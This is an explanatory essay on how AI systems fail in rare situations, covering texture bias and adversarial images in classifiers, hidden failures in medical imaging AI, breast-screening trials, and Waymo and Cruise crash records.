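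Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass. It may then fail on a cow on a beach or report grazing sheep on an empty green hillside. Collecting more photographs often doesn't help, because most of the new cows will be on grass too, and training does little to correct errors on the rare cows that aren't. Similar shortcuts in classifiers of skin and chest images can affect patients.

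Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but the rats were smelling the paint. This example weakens any direct inference from a shortcut to a general lack of understanding. A shortcut shows that the learner could solve the task without the ability the experimenter had in mind, but not what the same learner would have done with a better task.

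### Shape and texture

The best-known test of which features classifiers use sets two of them against each other. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers ignored answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated

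shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%. ResNet-50's was 22.1%, so the network usually classified the cat as an elephant. Three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Texture is a good shortcut on ImageNet. A network that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, far too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary test images. To remove the shortcut, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network scored only 10% on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, and it was more accurate than the ordinary version under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise. Both versions had the same design, so the texture bias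 came largely from the training data.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the cue-conflict test measures. They point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture, and that it often carried colours and bits of outline with it. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy models and people kept. When texture was smoothed away, ResNet-50 kept 80%. When the picture was cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the squares were shuffled, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods and 76% for people.

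In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that the shape-bias ratio hides how well a network uses either shape or texture. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Many cue-conflict images are also hard for anyone to recognise.

These criticisms make the 22% figure a poor measure of how much networks depend on texture, but the tests with shuffled pictures still show that networks depend more than people do on small local details. In October 2026, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* also reported that standard networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of images with conflicting shapes and textures, and that training them with the help of language moved them clearly towards shape.

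### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe called the fast gradient sign method. The change to the image is

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of pixel values, y is the correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, and J is the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for every pixel value, how fast the error grows as that value increases. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value goes up or down by the same small amount ε. Adding these changes, η, to a photograph changed GoogLeNet's answer,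 although people could not see the difference. In a separate test, another network misclassified 89.4% of such images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by arguing that networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct label is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. If every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up and the score falls by ε × *m* × *n*. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical change is about ε × *m* × √*n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change aimed at lowering the score has nearly 400 times the effect of random noise of the same size. This fits the fact that classifiers tolerate random noise much better than aimed changes.

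Linearity is probably not the whole explanation for why image classifiers misread photographs altered to fool them. That explanation assumes that a network is close to linear between a photograph and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images usually lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

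In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data instead.

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another category at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until a trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat". To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
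4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing else.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The second network classified the ordinary photographs with good accuracy. It must have learned to do this from the alterations, because the visible animals had no connection with the labels. The alterations therefore did more than exploit a quirk of the first network, which would have taught the second nothing useful about cats. In another version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog was labeled a cat. The visible animals would have taught the network the wrong answers, but what it learned still carried over to ordinary photographs.

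Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photographs contain "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the category well but that people can't make sense of and that a tiny change can reverse. On this account, the classifier's error is less like a malfunction than it seems, because the altered dog photo contains real evidence for "cat", of a kind that was reliable in the training data, and nothing in training taught the network to disregard it. People could not have warned about this shortcut because they can't see it. The account also implies that a program can predict labels very well partly by using information that has little to do with what people mean by "cat".

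Other researchers have questioned how general these features are and how different they are from the ones people use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are as useful as ordinary features, arguing that if they were, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) holds that some adversarial images use no such features and instead exploit blind spots in one set of weights. These features could explain some adversarial images and blind spots could explain others. The relabelling experiment shows that the alterations contain predictive patterns, but not that every successful attack relies on them.

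The features may also be less foreign to people than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small fragments of things people use, such as a cat's whiskers, to which a network gives too much weight. Human vision isn't wholly immune to adversarial changes either. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and others constructed images that fooled both classifiers and people with limited time to look. Still, an effect on hurried viewers is far weaker than the near-total failure of some networks.

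### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

As networks improved, it became hard to find tests of recognition on which people still did better. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), this is a main reason why researchers have turned from counting errors to comparing them. The usual measure is error consistency, which is a statistic called Cohen's kappa applied to the list of items each observer gets right:

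κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Out of 100 items, each observer gets 10 wrong, and they share 7 of those errors instead of the 1 expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when they fail on exactly the same items and 0 when they share no more errors than expected by chance.

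The counts that Russakovsky and colleagues published in 2014 are enough to calculate kappa for the original contest between person and machine. The main annotator and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of the 1,500 images and both wrong on 30, which gives a kappa of about 0.30. The two human annotators had 204 images in common, and their kappa is about 0.23. That figure is very uncertain, since they were both wrong on only five images, but it suggests that people don't automatically fail on the same images, especially when success depends heavily on having studied dog breeds. A low kappa between a network and a person therefore means little unless it is compared with the kappa between people.

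Differences in accuracy also limit how high kappa can be. If a person is right on 90% of images and a network on 99%, kappa can't exceed about 0.17, even if the person also misclassifies every image that the network does. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that kappa necessarily approaches zero as a network's accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low agreement reported in earlier work to differences in accuracy. Researchers therefore tend to use blurred, noisy or otherwise difficult images, on which both people and networks make many errors.

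A gap remains on such images. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy, and compared networks with people at each level of difficulty. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, came closest. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images, but under mild distortion their errors were less like people's.

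Questions about pictures give a similar result. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested 20 models, and the best kappa with people was about 0.4. A person's kappa with the other participants was 0.63 or 0.51, depending on when the question appeared, but it fell to 0.37 or 0.39 when people saw the picture only briefly. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared ten people on a test of visual grouping and found an average kappa of 0.489 between pairs, with a range from 0.150 to 0.812. Some pairs of people therefore had a lower kappa than the best models had with people in general.

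Greater accuracy alone has not closed the gap, and size may matter less than the kind of training. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work by Muttenthaler and others in which agreement with human concepts depended more on what a network was trained to do than on how large it was. The good results for vision-language models also suggest this, since training on captions rewards a network for making distinctions that people put into words. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that blurring the images, which removes fine detail, also brings networks' errors closer to people's. We would expect this if the errors differ partly because networks use fine patterns that people don't.

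## Medical imaging systems and small groups of patients

Networks similar to those that classify photographs also look for disease in X-rays and other scans. Shortcuts can do more harm there, because the patients for whom a shortcut fails may be the ones in most danger. A dataset's labels often don't distinguish these patients from others. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. If nobody has recorded which images belong to which group, a test can't show that a network does badly on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification.

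### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and makes the lung collapse. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

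| Pneumothorax images in the test set | Share | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

The overall figure mostly reflects patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax. A radiologist discovered the fault while reviewing the network's errors, when many of the missed cases turned out to have no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether the patient had a drain, and calculated the figure for each group separately.

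The gap may exist because the network was detecting drains, because untreated cases are harder to see, or both. The researchers don't report how well radiologists did on each group. Testing the network on the same X-rays with the drains edited out would help to separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the 0.87 would overestimate how well the network finds untreated patients.

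A system can also do badly on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Another network detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The researchers found this after a radiologist labelled the types of fracture in the test set. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects just a few misses, and people probably miss subtle fractures more often too.

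Labelling every possible subgroup takes a lot of work, and the labeller has to think of the right ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, grouping images by the network's internal activity and comparing the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, only 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, a difference that would have given a human reviewer a good clue. The method did not usefully separate the subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

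*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures don't always match the information developers have about patients. A check by age or sex, for example, can miss a fault that depends on how a technician took the image. Grouping images by a network's internal activity may also miss the fault because, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training pushes networks to discard variation that doesn't help predict the label.

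### Rulers and hospitals

When a skin lesion worries dermatologists, they often photograph it with a ruler beside it. In 2018 Akhila Narla and colleagues at Stanford University reported that their skin-cancer classifier seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photo included a ruler. They had noticed the pattern in the classifier's answers and traced it to their data, where lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant. To measure the effect properly, a researcher could photograph the same lesions with and without a ruler.

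Researchers found a similar problem with pneumonia when they tested a network at a hospital system that had supplied none of its training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861 on the two sets combined. This rule is useless to a doctor at either hospital, because it gives every patient there the same score.

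A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the AUC there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89, but even the top of that range is below 0.931.

The researchers then trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The letters that mark a patient's left or right side were among the features that revealed the hospital. This shows that the images contain information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

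Zech and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two institutions, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were divided. When both institutions had the same rate, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training institutions. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network did better on new images from those two, but not on images from Indiana. The difference in rates meant that learning which hospital an image came from helped the network predict pneumonia.

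### Radiologists and AI on rare findings

People can learn from very few examples, so some researchers expected radiologists to keep an advantage over AI in uncommon diseases. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (2024), with 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases from Stanford's hospital. The radiologists read an average of 46 cases each, without help from AI, and judged how likely each of 79 findings was.

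The researchers compared them with two programs. CheXpert had learned from X-rays labelled for particular findings and could assess only 12 of the 79. CheXzero had learned from more than 377,000 X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. To assess a finding, it calculates whether the image better matches a phrase for the finding being present or one for it being absent. It can therefore assess any finding someone can describe, even if nobody has labelled examples of it.

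Many of the findings have no definitive test, so a panel of chest specialists also estimated the probabilities, and their average served as the standard. The measure, called concordance, is

C = probability that a reader ranks case *i* above case *j*, given that the panel ranks *i* above *j*

As with the AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The radiologists averaged 0.58 over the 79 findings and CheXzero averaged 0.67. CheXpert averaged 0.72 on its 12 findings, but its average over all 79 falls below 0.54 if it gets 0.5 for each finding it can't assess. Four of the 12 findings that all three could assess were present in fewer than 2% of cases. CheXpert did much worse on these four than on more common findings, while CheXzero still did better than the radiologists.

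Agarwal and colleagues conclude that programs like CheXzero have overtaken radiologists on rare findings, at least in predictive ability. They add that turning a ranking into a diagnosis still requires someone to decide how high a score should count as disease, which is especially hard for rare findings. For 45 of the 79 findings, the panel gave no case a probability above 50%, so the comparison often involved small differences in suspicion rather than clear examples of disease.

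The way ties are scored may also have favoured the programs. A tie counts as half right, so a radiologist who gives a rare finding a probability of zero in nearly every case will score close to 0.5 on it. A program's finely graded scores rarely tie. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not CheXzero's advantage on the more common findings.

The results are good evidence against the general claim that people do better on whatever is rare. But they don't rule out hidden stratification, because the researchers had to name all 79 findings in advance. A program could rank pneumothorax cases well overall and still miss many of the untreated ones.

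### General models on difficult and altered images

CheXpert and CheXzero were built for chest X-rays, but doctors and patients now also show scans to general chatbots. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models on 50 difficult cases from X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, tested two months later, scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. The researchers deliberately chose cases that separate experts from novices, so these scores don't measure how often the models err in ordinary practice.

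A second version of the test has 200 cases and lets models answer "I don't know", which scores zero. The more confident a model is, the more points it gains for a correct answer or loses for a wrong one. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists when only correct diagnoses counted, but the models were worse at recognising when they might be wrong. Several would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

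AI systems also make some of the same errors as people. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead. They report that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Radiologists also tend to overlook a second abnormality once they have found one, which they call "satisfaction of search".

Other errors are harder to imagine in a radiologist. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images, and that medical benchmarks were among the most prone to this problem. The models described the missing images and reasoned from those descriptions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image.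 GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing. Many such questions are public, so the model may have been trained on some of them, or it may have used patterns in the answer options.

A model that can guess without an image may still use the image when it has one. Changing the image while keeping the question the same is therefore a more informative test. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although the researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

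Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran a larger test on eight systems whose weights anyone can download. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another patient's for which the correct answer was the opposite. One system answered yes every time. Four systems did use the images, but after the swap even they repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems tested are not the strongest available, so the gap with radiologists may be smaller for the best ones.

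The same research shows how a benchmark can conceal this. In one group of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. A language model that received no images scored 91.8% on these questions, higher than any of the models that used the images.

### What a screening trial measures

The evidence from breast screening is much more favourable to AI. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), or to screening with AI. The AI program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers. The trial mainly measured the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last screening.

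Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out a 20% increase, which this interval does. The trial shows that screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports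 that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

A trial like this has a big advantage over a benchmark in measuring rare failures, because it can count the effects of faults that nobody had thought of. If the AI program had such a fault, any cancers that screening missed because of it would still add to the interval cancer rate once doctors diagnosed them. The trial also measured the program and radiologists working together, which is what matters to patients, although the radiologists may have caught some of the program's errors.

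But the total can still hide failures in a small group of patients. The published rates imply about 420 cancers among the women screened with AI, of which about 82 were interval cancers. Suppose about eight of the 420 (2%) were of an unusual type and screening with AI missed them all. Standard screening would have found about six of the eight, so the failure would add only about six interval cancers. This would raise the interval cancer rate by about 0.11 per 1,000 women, well within the trial's margin of error, and better results on common cancers could easily offset the increase.

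Researchers can look for such failures by comparing subgroups. In MASAI, the gain in the share of cancers found was consistent across age and breast density. It held for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Comparing the unusual type separately might reveal a complete failure, but with eight cases a moderate failure would be hard to tell from chance. Researchers can make this comparison only if the type has been recorded.

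A trial that began in England in November 2026 should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is more than six times as many as in MASAI, so the trial should include many more cases of each rare type of cancer.

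## Driverless cars and unusual road situations

A driverless car can encounter anything that happens on a street, including situations nobody thought to test, whereas a breast-screening program only receives mammograms. Researchers can also compare driverless cars with human drivers over many millions of miles, because police and government records show how often people crash.

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Waymo's software detects the objects around the car, predicts what each will do and plans a path. When the software's confidence is low, it can send a question to a remote worker, who gives advice but doesn't drive the car.

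### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
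|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, since two human drivers who collide have each had a crash. (Comparing Waymo's cars with the number of human crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.)

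People also don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the airbag and serious-injury figures.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an older, smaller, peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles with the same basic method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable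 person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of about 60 to 76% that accounts only for chance in the 64 crashes. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

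The results by city are less consistent. IIHS found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but a 35% reduction in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's, though this figure is based on few crashes. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

Waymo's advantage also varies with the kind of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end crashes fell much less, to 88 instead of 169, and in most of these another driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from all the driverless companies and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, their cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit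 them, while human drivers hit others as often as they were hit.

### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard, as Streetsblog NYC points out. The human figures include people who were drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A driverless car is never drunk, tired or distracted, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. This is a benefit, because the drivers its cars replace include such people, but the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars drive better than a sober and attentive person.

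Nobody can calculate that directly, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted. As a rough estimate, suppose impaired, tired and distracted drivers caused half of the human injury crashes. Removing those crashes, but keeping the miles those people drove, would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 1.9 per million miles, which is still almost three times Waymo's rate of 0.67.

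Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a Waymo on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and calculated that this explained about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82% too. So empty cars may make Waymo's crashes look milder, but they don't explain why there are fewer of them.

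The comparison is also weak evidence of how the cars would perform elsewhere. They drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas has much snow, and the human figures aren't adjusted for the time of day. These limits matter more for predicting how Waymo will do as it expands than for judging its record so far.

### How many miles it takes

The 183 injury crashes are enough to estimate Waymo's injury rate to within about 15%, but deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. If Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, its true rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles by the rule of three (3/271.3 million). That would only just show that Waymo was no worse than human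 drivers.

Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes that other drivers caused. Counting two of these crashes would raise the upper limit to about 2.3 per 100 million miles. Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Waymo would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate was 80% below a human rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in March, and at that pace the remaining miles would take about four and a half years. A fleet whose true rate was exactly 80% lower would average three fatal crashes over 1.2 billion miles, so in practice Waymo would need to drive further.

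All of this assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo changes its software often. It combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. That is reasonable for measuring its overall effect on safety, but the earlier miles may provide no evidence about a fault that a new release introduces.

### The Cruise crash

Mileage is even less useful for ruling out one kind of failure. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then it pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

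The software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. It was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor crash of that kind, which is usually sensible. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had lost track of the woman although her legs were visible to one camera. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

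Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed their software so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that the old software would have caused a similar crash once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles at the time. To rule out a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles, a company needs to drive about 30 million miles without one. If the failure occurs once in 100 million miles, the company needs 300 million, which is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

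### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the car turned in front of the bus, passed close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

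Waymo explained the cause in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

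People pass school buses illegally too, usually because they are impatient, inattentive or unsure of the law. Very few would stop correctly and then drive on to make way for a bus that was not about to move.

Waymo found the fault in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The fix gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But the fix didn't end the violations. The Austin school district counted 19, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the software updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the update yet. In one of the 19 cases, a car drove on while a student was crossing in front of it.

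On 12 January 2026, nearly two months after every car had the fix, an empty Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students. According to federal crash investigators' preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

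This time, the software worked correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo uses remote workers partly to deal with the long tail, because they can interpret scenes that the software has trouble interpreting. But they also reintroduce the human errors that driverless cars are supposed to avoid. The five other vehicles that passed the bus show that the mistake wasn't unique to machines, though few human drivers would stop for a bus and then believe a remote worker a thousand miles away who told them it wasn't there.

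In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents took place after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the number of citations also depends on cameras and police, and schools close for the summer.

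### One fault in every car

The recall filing lists 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. This is correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail in the same way because they share a cause.

If each of 3,067 human drivers independently had a 1% chance of some dangerous misunderstanding about school buses, about 31 of them would have it, and more than 50 would be very surprising. If 3,067 cars all run one program with a 1% chance of an equivalent fault, the expected number of faulty cars is also about 31, but the actual number will be either zero or 3,067. In the worst case, about a hundred times as many cars as human drivers would have the problem.

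Shared software also makes repair easier. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, and no campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that fast. But the fleet drove about 14 million miles between mid-September and the start of the repair, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported at the time.

A single event can also make many cars fail at once, even without a faulty release. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car first sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Such requests are normally rare and spread out, but during the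 power cut they arrived together. The workers fell behind, and cars waiting at intersections blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less delay.

This problem depended on how many cars needed help at once. A test of a single car at a dark traffic light could easily have missed it, because that car would have got its answer promptly. The problem also barely shows in crash statistics, which don't count a car that blocks an ambulance's route without hitting anything.

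### Fewer injuries or a separate standard

Some people conclude that the total number of injuries is what matters. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the same distance. Most of those crashes would have happened if Waymo had kept its cars off the road until they stopped failing in strange ways. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

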